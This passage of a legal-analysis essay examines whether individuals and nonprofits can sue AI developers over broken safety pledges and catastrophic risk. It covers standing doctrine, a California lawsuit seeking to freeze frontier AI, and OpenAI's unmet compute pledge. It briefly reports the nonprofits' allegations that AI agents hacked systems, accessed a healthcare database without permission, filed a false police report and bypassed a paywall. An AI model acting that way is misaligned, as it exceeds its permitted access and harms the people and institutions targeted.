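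He also pointed out that nearly a quarter of the class had false alerts sent to potential creditors within seven months, and asked, "If 25 percent is insufficient, then, pray tell, what percentage is?" The majority's reckless-driver example suggests an answer: the 1,853 people whose alerts were sent were like those the driver hit, and the rest were like those who got home safely. That answer is less convincing than it sounds, because the claims covered 46 months and the two sides had agreed on what happened in only seven of them. TransUnion may well have sent out more reports in the other months, but the majority said that the plaintiffs should have proved that it did.

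Thomas's main argument was that early courts let people sue over a violation of their private rights, such as a trespass on their land, without showing any damage. They required damage only when the defendant had violated a duty owed to the whole community. TransUnion owed its duties under the credit-reporting law to each consumer individually, so Thomas would have let all 8,185 sue. Justice Elena Kagan thought the Constitution does require a concrete injury, but she expected her view to lead to the same result as his in nearly every case (Howe, 2021, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*).

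Thomas's approach could help a customer whose contract includes the safety pledge, because the company owes that duty to her personally. It probably wouldn't help a bystander, because a promise to the world at large looks more like a duty to the community, and Thomas would require someone suing over that kind of duty to show damage as well as a breach.

Standing to seek an injunction can depend on whether the risk of future injury is "substantial." In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), an anti-abortion group wanted to challenge an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. The Supreme Court unanimously found standing, saying that a future injury can suffice if it is "certainly impending" or if there is a "substantial risk" of it. The Court had acknowledged the second option only in a footnote in *Clapper*. In *TransUnion*, it asked for a risk that is both imminent and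 substantial, which sounds somewhat stricter. The Court gave no percentage in either case. The Ohio group did not need one because a state panel had already found probable cause that its earlier statement about a congressman broke the law, and the group planned to say much the same again.

### Is risk a harm?

Philosophers and legal scholars have argued about the same question without being bound by precedent. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, defends the view that risk is a harm. An essay in the student law journal Lex Loci (2013) summarises her thesis as treating exposure to risk as equivalent to traditional harms such as physical injury. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2023) quotes her statement of the usual rule, that there can be no damages in tort "if no one has been harmed". If she is right, someone exposed to a risk already meets the requirement of harm.

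People behave as if risk were bad for them. They pay extra for safer cars, and hardly anyone would agree to play Russian roulette for nothing. If a stranger forced a woman to play one round and she survived, most people would think that something terrible had been done to her, but that may be only because the stranger wronged her, not because the risk harmed her. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without his noticing. On several plausible accounts Beth wrongs Adam, but it is a separate question whether she also harms him. Federal courts ask about harm, so even if a developer wrongs everybody on Earth by risking their lives, they may have no claim for damages.

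The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objects that in a deterministic world, someone with full information would already know whether the harm will happen. Risk would then be only a measure of ignorance, and being ignorant of your future is not a setback to your health. According to Lex Loci, Finkelstein replies that this matters only if outcomes such as injuries are the only harms that deserve compensation, which is the point in dispute. The reply is fair, but it doesn't give Perry a positive reason to count risk as a harm too.

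Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, attacks risk in the frequentist sense, which is roughly how often a harm occurs in a group of people. He thinks regulators should stop relying on it, and that imposing it should not be a tort if torts require harm. The ozone case's figure of 1 in 200,000 is open to a similar criticism, because it was the same for a fair-skinned surfer in San Diego and a night-shift worker in Seattle, whose chances of skin cancer were surely different. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, also concludes that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests. She adds that neither utilitarian reasoning nor justice supports making people pay for it.

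But there is a good practical argument for making companies pay for added risk, at least for catastrophes. The hypothetical company that cancelled its test could never pay for a $300 billion disaster, but it could pay $300 million for the added risk on the day it cancelled the test. If it had to, cancelling would no longer be profitable. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta defend a general theory of this kind, in which people are liable for imposing risks on others, against objections from Perry and the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein.

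Everyone imposes small risks on everyone else, which seems like a reason to limit liability for risk to dangers too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, rather than reject it altogether. Without a limit, every driver would owe every pedestrian a fraction of a cent, and someone would have to calculate each amount. For ordinary accidents, it is much cheaper to wait and make the driver who hits someone pay.

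### The same arithmetic for an AI disaster

Suppose a developer breaks its pledge, and this adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 5 percent of people. Each person's added risk of death is 1/10,000 × 5/100, or 1 in 200,000, the same as the industry's figure in the ozone case.

On that number alone, the bystander has a better claim than the environmental group had. She risks death, whereas the court relied on a figure for nonfatal cancers. Her risk also probably falls within the year or two before the company replaces the model, while the cancers would have appeared over a lifetime. In a country of 340 million people, the expected number of deaths from the breach is 1,700.

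The difference is in how those deaths are distributed. The cancers were more or less independent of one another, but in the AI disaster either a huge number of people die or nobody does. For a group with 500,000 members, the two cases compare as follows:

| | Ozone rule (industry's estimate) | AI breach |
|---|---|---|
| Added risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected number of members harmed | 2.5 | 2.5 |
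| Chance that at least one member is harmed | about 92 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Members harmed if the disaster happens | not applicable | about 25,000 |

The environmental group in the ozone case could say that some of its members would probably get cancer, but a group suing over the AI breach would have to admit that, in all likelihood, none of its members will ever be hurt. A judge who follows the reasoning in the ozone case would probably rule against the group suing over AI.

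It isn't obvious that this should matter, because each member is in just as much danger in both cases. Kavanaugh refused to add members' risks together, and if the only question is how likely a particular person is to be harmed, it makes no difference whether others would die with her. But his approach doesn't help the bystander either, because a 1 in 200,000 chance of death, taken alone, is very unlikely to count as a "substantial probability". Her best argument is the idea in *Baur* that a more severe harm needs less probability, but even that might not cover a risk as small as 1 in 200,000.

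She may never reach that argument, because there is no accepted way to estimate the 1 in 10,000. In the ozone case, both sides used the same model, and their answers differed by a factor of about 1.6. No AI disaster on this scale has happened, so any figure is an expert's degree of belief. If her expert says 1 in 1,000 and the company's says 1 in a million, her own added risk is anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 million. The 5 percent is also a guess. General forecasts about the dangers of AI won't help much, since she needs an estimate of how much this one breach added to the risk. The judges in the tire case rejected estimates based on far better data.

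More frequent and less dramatic harms are easier to measure because actual incidents can be counted. Suppose that hackers break into 20 of the country's 5,000 hospitals in a typical year, and into 30 in the year after a developer releases a model without its promised security test. If a hospital can show that the model caused the increase, its added risk is 10 in 5,000, or 1 in 500 a year, which is 400 times the ozone figure.

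## Four nonprofits ask a California court to freeze frontier AI

In a California state court, a plaintiff may be able to avoid this arithmetic. The state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a private person who has lost even a little money to such a practice can sue. Four nonprofits sued under the UCL in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI want to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies from building more capable models. They say they have already suffered a loss because they had to drop other work to deal with the danger. Public Citizen lost the tire case, where it relied on its members' risk of dying in a crash.

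### What the order would stop

The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most or all mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
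- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits want the court to bar each defendant from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best one on the day of the lawsuit, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want it to bar the defendants from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct work on more capable ones.

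The freeze does not fit the complaints very well. The nonprofits allege that today's systems are already "autonomously breaking the law and causing harm", but the freeze would let those systems stay on the market. The wording also seems to let a developer release a stronger model that it had on 12 November but had not yet released. Each company would stay at its own level, so whichever was ahead would keep its lead. Someone would also have to decide whether a new model that is better at chemistry but worse at hacking counts as "more capable".

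Hunt's proposed pause would have ended once OpenAI met his conditions. The freeze, as EconoTimes describes it, has no such conditions, although a California court can modify an injunction when circumstances change.

Florida asked a judge in September to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman, who responded that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". An order against all five developers would come closer to covering the whole industry.

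Such an order might even help the companies with another legal problem. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competitors face much less legal risk if they stop because a judge orders them to than if they agree among themselves to stop.

Meta declined to comment, and Claims Journal reports that the other defendants did not immediately respond. None had filed a response in court by 13 November, and no judge had ruled. Defendants in a California civil case normally have 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so their first responses need not come before mid-December.

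### The executives' own warnings

Hunt alleged mostly that harms "could" happen. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits have tried to make a stronger case by quoting the people who run the companies. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They quote Elon Musk of SpaceX on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Their quote from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is milder and mentions "safety concerns" and keeping control.

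Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it, and it would be awkward for Anthropic to call its chief executive's estimate absurd. But Amodei's 25 percent covers AI as a whole, including developers outside this lawsuit, and it includes very bad outcomes in which not everyone dies. It also doesn't show how much of the risk a freeze would remove. The quotations are better evidence that the executives knew of a serious danger than of its size.

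The plaintiffs may get more help from a less quotable passage in the documents for Anthropic's November 2026 share offering, where the company told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. A judge may discount this, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly so that investors can't sue them later. But a plaintiff who wants an injunction usually has to show that money afterwards would be inadequate, and Anthropic, a defendant, has more or less conceded that it would be.

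The nonprofits also allege that AI agents have already tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gotten into an Australian government healthcare database without permission, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These allegations are much more concrete than Hunt's. However, bypassing a paywall is weak evidence that a model might kill everybody, and none of the victims of these incidents is a plaintiff.

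Hetzscholdt (2026) analyzes the 63-page complaint in a newsletter article, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. He finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but thinks the injunction will be considerably harder to win. He objects that the nonprofits tend to treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. He argues that society manages the risk of new drugs, even though nobody can predict exactly how they will behave either.

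That objection is reasonable, but the comparison also helps the nonprofits. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new drug, while no American regulator has to approve a new AI model. The nonprofits make a similar point when they complain that no other industry may "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

### Development is the target, not broken promises

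None of the five practices is a broken promise, and Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the lawsuit as an attempt to stop the development itself. On this theory, a company could keep every pledge and still lose. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks. According to EconoTimes, it has no sanctions and no mandatory timeline. Complying fully with the accord would be a poor defence, because the nonprofits allege that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists.

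The same allegation could have supported a case about broken pledges. If the nonprofits proved that a company carried on despite knowing it could not control its models, they could argue that it broke its Seoul promise to stop.

There are at least two good reasons not to argue the case that way. First, the companies wrote the thresholds and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Second, a private plaintiff who says a company's statements were deceptive usually has to show that she relied on them herself, which would be hard for an advocacy group that never believed the pledges.

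Challenging development avoids both problems but creates a bigger one, because the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that building the most advanced AI is unlawful when no American statute prohibits it.

### Why the nonprofits used the UCL

The UCL helps the nonprofits here because it covers "unlawful" business practices, which include those that violate some other law. A plaintiff can usually challenge such a practice under the UCL even when the other law gives her no right to sue. For that other law, the nonprofits rely on public nuisance, which Hunt also used.

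A private person who sues directly for public nuisance in California must show a special injury, different from the rest of the public's. A danger to all of humanity is nearly the opposite of that. The nonprofits can instead try to show a loss of money under the UCL.

Private plaintiffs suing under the UCL can get only injunctions and restitution, not damages, and civil penalties are reserved for public officials. These limits don't affect the four nonprofits, which asked only for an injunction. A plaintiff with a small loss can still seek a broad injunction, because the California Supreme Court confirmed in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a private person who meets the UCL's standing rule may seek one that protects the general public.

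Article III of the US Constitution does not bind state courts, and California once let almost anyone sue under the UCL on the public's behalf. Some lawyers abused this rule. A Beverly Hills firm used a shell organisation to sue large numbers of car repair shops and restaurants over minor violations, then offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. In November 2004 voters approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. Officials such as the state's attorney general are exempt from this requirement.

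Under the UCL, a higher chance of dying doesn't count as lost money or property. So the bystander from the previous sections, who has lost only some of her safety, is in one respect worse off than in federal court. She couldn't sue even if her risk were 50 percent, unless she had also spent or lost something because of it.

### How little money is enough

*Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) was about locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained some foreign parts. The locks worked, and the manufacturer argued that the buyers had received what they paid for. The California Supreme Court held that buyers who would not have bought the locks without the label had lost the money they paid. It also said that an injury in fact need only be an "identifiable trifle", and that a plaintiff can seek an injunction even if she has no right to get her money back.

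*Kwikset* is the most helpful decision for a customer suing over a safety pledge. Someone who would not have paid $20 a month for a chatbot without the company's promise to test its models can claim she lost $20. She doesn't have to prove that the untested model was dangerous, just as the lock buyers didn't have to prove that a foreign screw was worse. But most subscribers have probably never heard of such a promise.

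The nonprofits need *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) to establish standing because they are not suing as customers. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of threatening to drop doctors who sent patients to providers outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said the policy unlawfully interfered with medical judgment. Its staff spent about 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising members and contacting officials, time they could have spent on other work.

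The lower courts ruled for Aetna. The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed, reasoning that staff time is a valuable resource and that an organisation loses something when an unfair practice forces it to use that time differently. The court set three main conditions. The organisation must have had a genuine mission before it responded to the practice, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be independent of the lawsuit. The first condition would exclude a shell like the one the Beverly Hills firm used, and the last stops a group from creating standing by paying a lawyer to sue.

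Suppose a nonprofit's staff, paid $60 an hour, spend 100 hours warning the public about escaped AI agents and 50 hours helping the group's lawyers on the same issue. The 50 hours of legal help don't count toward standing. The other 100 hours cost the group $6,000, which is probably enough.

Standing decides only who may bring the case, so $6,000 of staff time could let a group ask for an order worth billions to the other side. The nonprofits would still have to prove the nuisance and persuade the judge to grant a freeze, and the probability of a disaster matters as much as ever then.

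### Testing the nonprofits' losses

All four plaintiffs say they diverted staff or money from other projects to deal with the dangers from "each of the companies' advancing AI models", in the words of ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The word "each" matters because every defendant is entitled to ask what loss its own conduct caused the plaintiffs. A group that spent 100 hours responding only to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July could claim that loss against OpenAI but would not yet have a loss to claim against Meta.

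The groups are not equally well placed:

- Public Citizen has campaigned on consumer safety since the 1970s, so it can easily show a genuine mission older than the dispute. It also does so much else that AI work could plausibly have displaced something.
- Heat Initiative presses technology companies to protect children. Its mission is genuine too, but it would need to explain how AI research agents or hacking threaten that mission in particular.
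- The Alliance for Secure AI, which started in 2025, has the closest connection to the subject. That is also its weakness, because the companies can say that a group founded to warn about AI has lost nothing by warning about AI. It should point to a specific project that it postponed.
- Irreplaceable Education Fund says it shifted resources from other work to AI risks, according to EconoTimes. Its claim depends on what that other work was and when the group took it up.

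The case can probably go ahead if even one of the four nonprofits has standing, since they are all asking for the same order. Public Citizen looks the most likely to have it.

The same losses would probably not establish standing in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), which the judge in Hunt's case cited for its test of future injury, medical groups opposed to abortion challenged the US drug regulator's decisions to relax its rules on an abortion pill. They said they had spent money on studies, petitions and public education at the expense of their other priorities. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against something.

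The groups had relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a landlord falsely told black people that it had no flats available. A fair-housing group could sue because the lies hampered its counselling service for home seekers. In 2024 the Court said that *Havens* was an unusual case and that the landlord had interfered directly with the group's core activities. Interfering with a group's services is different from giving it something new to campaign about.

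The two rules treat losses that a nonprofit might plead roughly as follows:

| Loss | UCL in state court | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent warning the public about AI agents | Probably enough | Not enough |
| Legal fees and research for the lawsuit | Not enough | Not enough |
| Repairs after an AI agent hacks the group's computers | Enough | Enough for damages; an injunction needs a threat of another attack |
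| Members' added risk of death | Not enough, because it is not money or property | Enough for an injunction only if the risk is imminent and substantial |

The federal rule seems better at keeping out groups that simply dislike what a defendant is doing. But it also keeps out the groups most likely to notice a broken safety pledge, and when the danger has not yet hurt anyone, no one else may be able to sue.

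The 2024 decision could also matter in state court. In the text of Proposition 64, voters declared their intent to stop lawyers from suing without a client injured "under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". In the Aetna case, the California judges drew on federal decisions about diverted resources, which the US Supreme Court narrowed a year later. The companies can argue that the California rule has lost its legal basis.

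The nonprofits can reply that voters in 2004 adopted federal law as it stood then, when many federal courts accepted this type of loss. Whoever is right, a trial judge in San Francisco has to follow the California Supreme Court, so the companies would probably have to win this argument on appeal.

### If the companies try to move the case

Defendants can sometimes remove a case (transfer it from state to federal court), normally within 30 days of receiving the complaint. The companies may want to do this because the federal rule on diverted resources is more favorable to them, but they would struggle to find a ground for removal.

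One common ground for moving a case to federal court is that the two sides come from different states. It doesn't normally apply when a defendant is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. Some federal judges let a defendant avoid this limit by moving the case before the plaintiffs have formally delivered the complaint to any California defendant. Even then, no plaintiff may share a home state with any defendant.

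Another ground for moving the case to federal court is that it depends on federal law. But the nonprofits have pleaded a state claim, and a defendant's argument that federal law overrides it is not normally enough to move the case. Oil companies tried to move climate lawsuits by California cities and counties on similar grounds, arguing that the cases were really about national energy policy, and the federal courts eventually sent them back to state court.

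Even if the companies succeeded in moving the case to federal court, it might not help them. The party that removes a case has to show that the federal court can hear it, so the companies would have to argue that the nonprofits have federal standing, though they would presumably rather argue the opposite. If they convinced the court that the nonprofits lack standing, the case would normally go back to San Francisco, and the companies would have gained a few months.

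The developers could still reach a federal court at the end of the case. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), taxpayers and a teachers' association had won a lawsuit in Arizona's state courts that they would have lacked standing to bring in federal court. The US Supreme Court still heard an appeal by the mining companies that had lost, because the state judgment injured them. A freeze would injure AI developers at least as clearly. The Court could then decide any federal question in the case, such as whether one state may halt a national industry, but it would have to accept the California courts' reading of the UCL.

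## OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge and the value of lost safety

The four nonprofits asked for a court order but no money. A plaintiff who wants damages has to put a figure on what the broken pledge cost her, which is hard with most safety pledges because nobody can measure a term like "sufficient resources". OpenAI's promise of computing power is easier to value because it specified a percentage and a deadline, and journalists have reported roughly how far OpenAI fell short. If a court can't value this breach, it will probably struggle to value breaches of other safety pledges.

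### What OpenAI promised and what it delivered

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means processing power, which for AI comes mostly from large numbers of specialised chips.

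OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to the promised 20 percent (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

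OpenAI did not respond to Jeremy Kahn's questions. In July 2024 five senators sent a letter from Senator Brian Schatz's office asking whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent of its compute for safety research over multiple years. It added that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team.

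OpenAI has a point that it did not promise the compute only to the team. In the announcement, it dedicated the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligent systems, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute. But it described its work on bias, misuse and the safety of current models as separate, so counting ordinary work on ChatGPT's safety toward the 20 percent would stretch the wording a good deal.

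The schedule was even vaguer. One of Jeremy Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. If the compute was due at an even 5 percent a year, OpenAI owed a little over 4 percent when it disbanded the team. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, it owed only 1 or 2 percent at that point and has until July 2027 to provide the rest.

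The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its compute has since grown tenfold, the pledge amounts to 2 percent of what it has now.

To test the measures of loss, assume the reading worst for OpenAI, in which it owed 20 percent of the compute it had secured and delivered 2 percent. Assume also that the secured compute was worth $1 billion, an invented figure. OpenAI then owed $200 million of compute, delivered $20 million, and kept $180 million for other uses.

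### The value of the promised research

Courts normally set contract damages to put the person who received a promise where she would have been if the other side had kept it. If a charity had paid OpenAI to do the research, it could ask for the missing $180 million of compute, or at least for its money back. But OpenAI made this promise to the public, and nobody paid for it.

Even if a member of the public may enforce the pledge, cases like *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal* (1962) could limit her damages. A coal company broke its promise to restore an Oklahoma couple's farm after strip mining. The work would have cost about $29,000 but raised the farm's value by only $300, and the court awarded $300. Other courts have awarded the cost of the work in similar cases, which seems fairer to a couple who insisted on the promise. But the couple owned the farm, and someone with no stake in OpenAI's chips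 would more likely get what the research was worth to her than what the computing power would have cost.

Nobody knows how much safer AI would be if OpenAI had given its Superalignment team the compute it pledged. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, and a source told Jeremy Kahn that a lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. More compute might have led to a breakthrough or only to more inconclusive experiments. OpenAI also planned to share the results broadly, including for use on other companies' models, so any benefit would have been spread across everyone, with each person receiving very little.

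The team's own researchers may have a better claim. Suppose one of them turned down a job paying $120,000 a year more because OpenAI had promised the compute, and the team closed ten months later. She could ask for the $100,000 she gave up by relying on the promise. That loss is real and easy to calculate, but it comes from a career decision and doesn't measure how much less safe anyone is.

### What customers overpaid

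A customer can avoid having to put a dollar value on the research by claiming that she overpaid. A current case about usage limits shows how this kind of claim works for an ordinary commercial promise.

Anthropic sold its Claude chatbot and coding tools on a Pro plan for about $20 a month and two Max plans, for $100 and $200. It advertised the Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. Karl Kahn, a subscriber, sued in federal court in San Francisco in June 2026. Karl Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on emails in which Anthropic had told subscribers how many hours a week they could expect with one of its models, Sonnet 4. Each subscriber got only the email about her own plan, so the shortfall became visible only when someone put the figures together:

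| Plan | Monthly price | Hours a week | Usage promised | Usage delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | about $20 | 40–80 | – | – |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 5 times Pro | 3.5 times Pro |
| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 20 times Pro | 6 times Pro |

Even here, the loss depends on the method used to calculate it. A Max 20x customer paid $200 a month for 20 units of usage, or $10 each, and received six. At the promised price, those six units were worth $60, so she lost $140 a month. But they would have cost $120 at Pro prices, which suggests she overpaid by only $80. A court can accept that range because both figures come from documented prices and hours.

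On 6 November 2026, in an *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main part of the case continue. Anthropic's Max plans gave five or 20 times more usage in each five-hour session, but their weekly limits were not five or 20 times higher. Tse thought customers who pay by the month could reasonably expect the extra usage by the month. According to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had explained the difference on a page "two hyperlinks away" from its main sales pages, but Tse did not think this was enough.

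Claims for negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract survived. A second plaintiff, Solomon Smith, also kept his claim under a California consumer statute, while Karl Kahn has to add detail showing that he used Claude for personal, not commercial, purposes. Anthropic challenged the consumer claim by arguing that the advertising would not deceive a reasonable customer, that a subscription is neither a good nor a service, and that the plaintiffs were not consumers. In that challenge, it did not argue that customers lose nothing when they pay for usage they don't receive.

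A ChatGPT subscriber could try to make the same case about the compute pledge. She would say that she paid $20 a month partly because OpenAI was spending a fifth of its compute on safety, but got a product from a company that wasn't. A federal court would accept this as an injury if she could prove it. That would be harder for her because OpenAI made its pledge in a research announcement, whereas Anthropic put its promise beside the price. Tse's reasoning weakens her case, since a customer who can't be expected to follow two links to a disclaimer probably didn't follow links to find a pledge.

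A subscriber who sues must also put a dollar value on the safety she did not get. Lawyers in overpayment cases often hire an expert to run a survey in which people choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and features. If people would pay $1 more a month for a chatbot whose maker keeps its safety promises, and competition would let the company charge that much more, each subscriber overpaid by $1 a month. Over a year, 10 million subscribers would have overpaid by $120 million.

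This is probably the most practical measure for a private plaintiff, because nobody has to estimate the chance of a disaster. Its flaw is that it compensates only subscribers, though research on controlling superintelligence protects them no more than anyone else, including people who have never used a chatbot. The amount owed also depends on the company's marketing, so a developer that never mentions safety to its customers owes them no refund, however dangerous its models are.

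### Giving back what OpenAI kept

OpenAI's own gain is easier to find. On the invented figures, OpenAI kept $180 million of compute that it had promised to safety research, and presumably used that compute to build and run products. Requiring OpenAI to hand over that gain would remove its reason to break the promise.

Restitution under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) returns only what belonged to the plaintiff. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company that represented a losing bidder for a South Korean radar contract alleged that the winner had used bribes and sexual favours, and it sought the winner's profits. The California Supreme Court refused to order this under the UCL because the profits had never belonged to the plaintiff. On the same principle, a subscriber can ask for her $20 back but cannot claim OpenAI's chips.

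Contract law may leave more room for a remedy. Nebraska took more water from a shared river than its agreement with Kansas allowed, and Nebraska's farmers gained more from the water than Kansas lost. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court awarded Kansas $3.7 million for its loss and a further $1.8 million of Nebraska's gain. The compute pledge is similar, since OpenAI could also gain more by keeping the compute than any one person lost. However, Kansas was a party to a binding agreement that Congress had approved, and few courts have given private plaintiffs this remedy.

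A plaintiff who wants restitution in federal court should also explain why damages would not be enough. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), a woman suing over a joint-health drink dropped her claim for damages so that a judge, not a jury, would decide on $32 million in restitution. The federal appeals court for the western states threw the case out because she had not shown that damages would be inadequate. In the Claude case, Tse dismissed the claims under the UCL and the false advertising law, with permission to amend them, though not necessarily for this reason.

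In *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, Meyer (2026) calls the pledge a material representation that appears to have been false, made while OpenAI was raising money from investors. Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US consumer finance regulator, cites the New Yorker's report that OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, said 20 percent had "never been realistic". If OpenAI's leaders knew that in July 2023, the pledge looks more like fraud than a plan that failed. But an investor who bought then has probably done extremely well, possibly in part because the compute went to products, so she may have no loss to recover even if she has good evidence that she was deceived.

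### One dollar for a broken promise

A plaintiff who can't prove any amount of loss might ask for nominal damages, a token sum such as $1. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), officials at a public college in Georgia had stopped a student from talking about his Christian faith on campus. The college then dropped its policy, so he no longer needed an injunction, and he had lost no money. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that he could still sue for nominal damages, because even a dollar partly redresses a completed violation of a legal right.

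A customer whose contract includes the pledge could sue for nominal damages. The dollar would hardly matter, but she might get internal records showing where the compute went and a judge's finding that OpenAI broke the pledge. Regulators and other plaintiffs could use both.

The ruling resolves only redressability. The subscriber would still have to show an injury, and three months later the Court held in *TransUnion* that the injury must be concrete and that a mere risk of future harm does not support damages. A student silenced by officials has a concrete injury, but a subscriber who got a working chatbot may not have one unless she can say that she overpaid. OpenAI might also pay the dollar. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, and Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, both thought that a defendant should be able to end such a case early by giving the plaintiff what she asked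 for.

A bystander who sues for negligence cannot recover nominal damages, because negligence requires actual damage. A legislature could set a fixed sum for each violation, but a federal court would still require a concrete injury.

### Precautions and fear

Someone who spends money to protect herself has an invoice showing how much she spent. In the earlier example of a model released without its security test, the release added a 1 in 500 yearly chance that hackers would break into a given hospital. If a break-in costs $10 million, the hospital's expected loss from the added risk is $20,000 a year. A $15,000 upgrade that removed that risk would be worth buying, and the hospital could ask the developer to pay for it.

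Federal courts are suspicious of such claims. Some of the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had flown abroad to talk to contacts in person because they feared the government was listening to their calls. The Supreme Court said people can't "manufacture standing" by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't certainly impending. Courts are more willing to let people sue over such spending once some harm has occurred. In *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015), a federal appeals court let customers sue over the cost of protecting themselves after hackers stole card data from a department store, but about 9,200 of the exposed cards already had fraudulent charges. The hospital would be in a similar position if the model had already helped hackers break into its neighbours.

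The amount people spend on precautions is a poor measure of the safety lost through OpenAI's compute shortfall. A household can't buy protection against an AI system that nobody knows how to control. A university could spend $5 million on some of the missing research itself, but OpenAI would argue that the money was a donation.

Some people are probably frightened of AI even though they have lost no money, but a reasonable fear may not be enough to recover damages. Michael Buckley was a pipefitter who worked in asbestos dust under New York's Grand Central Terminal for about an hour a day over roughly three years. His experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at between 1 and 5 percent. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a case under the federal law on injured railway workers, the Supreme Court held that he could not recover damages for his distress unless he developed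 symptoms. It also rejected a general right to a lump sum for medical checkups. The justices worried about a flood of claims, since millions of Americans had worked around asbestos.

California makes recovery slightly easier. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), a tire company had assured a landfill's operator that it would not send toxic waste there, then sent it anyway and contaminated the wells of people living nearby. The California Supreme Court said that people exposed to a toxic substance through negligence, but not yet ill, can recover for fear of cancer if reliable medical or scientific opinion shows that they will more likely than not get it. If the company acted with "oppression, fraud or malice", the risk need only be significant. The court also allowed recovery of the cost of medical checkups that the exposure made reasonably necessary.

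Firestone's broken assurance makes the case helpful to a plaintiff, and Murati's reported remark might support an argument for fraud. But Firestone's neighbours had drunk the water, whereas OpenAI's researchers running fewer experiments has not physically exposed anyone to anything. The chance that this shortfall will kill a given person is also surely far below 50 percent. Medical checkups are a poor fit as a remedy because they work by catching a disease early enough to treat it, and examining a person can't reveal early signs of an AI disaster.

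### Putting a price on the risk itself

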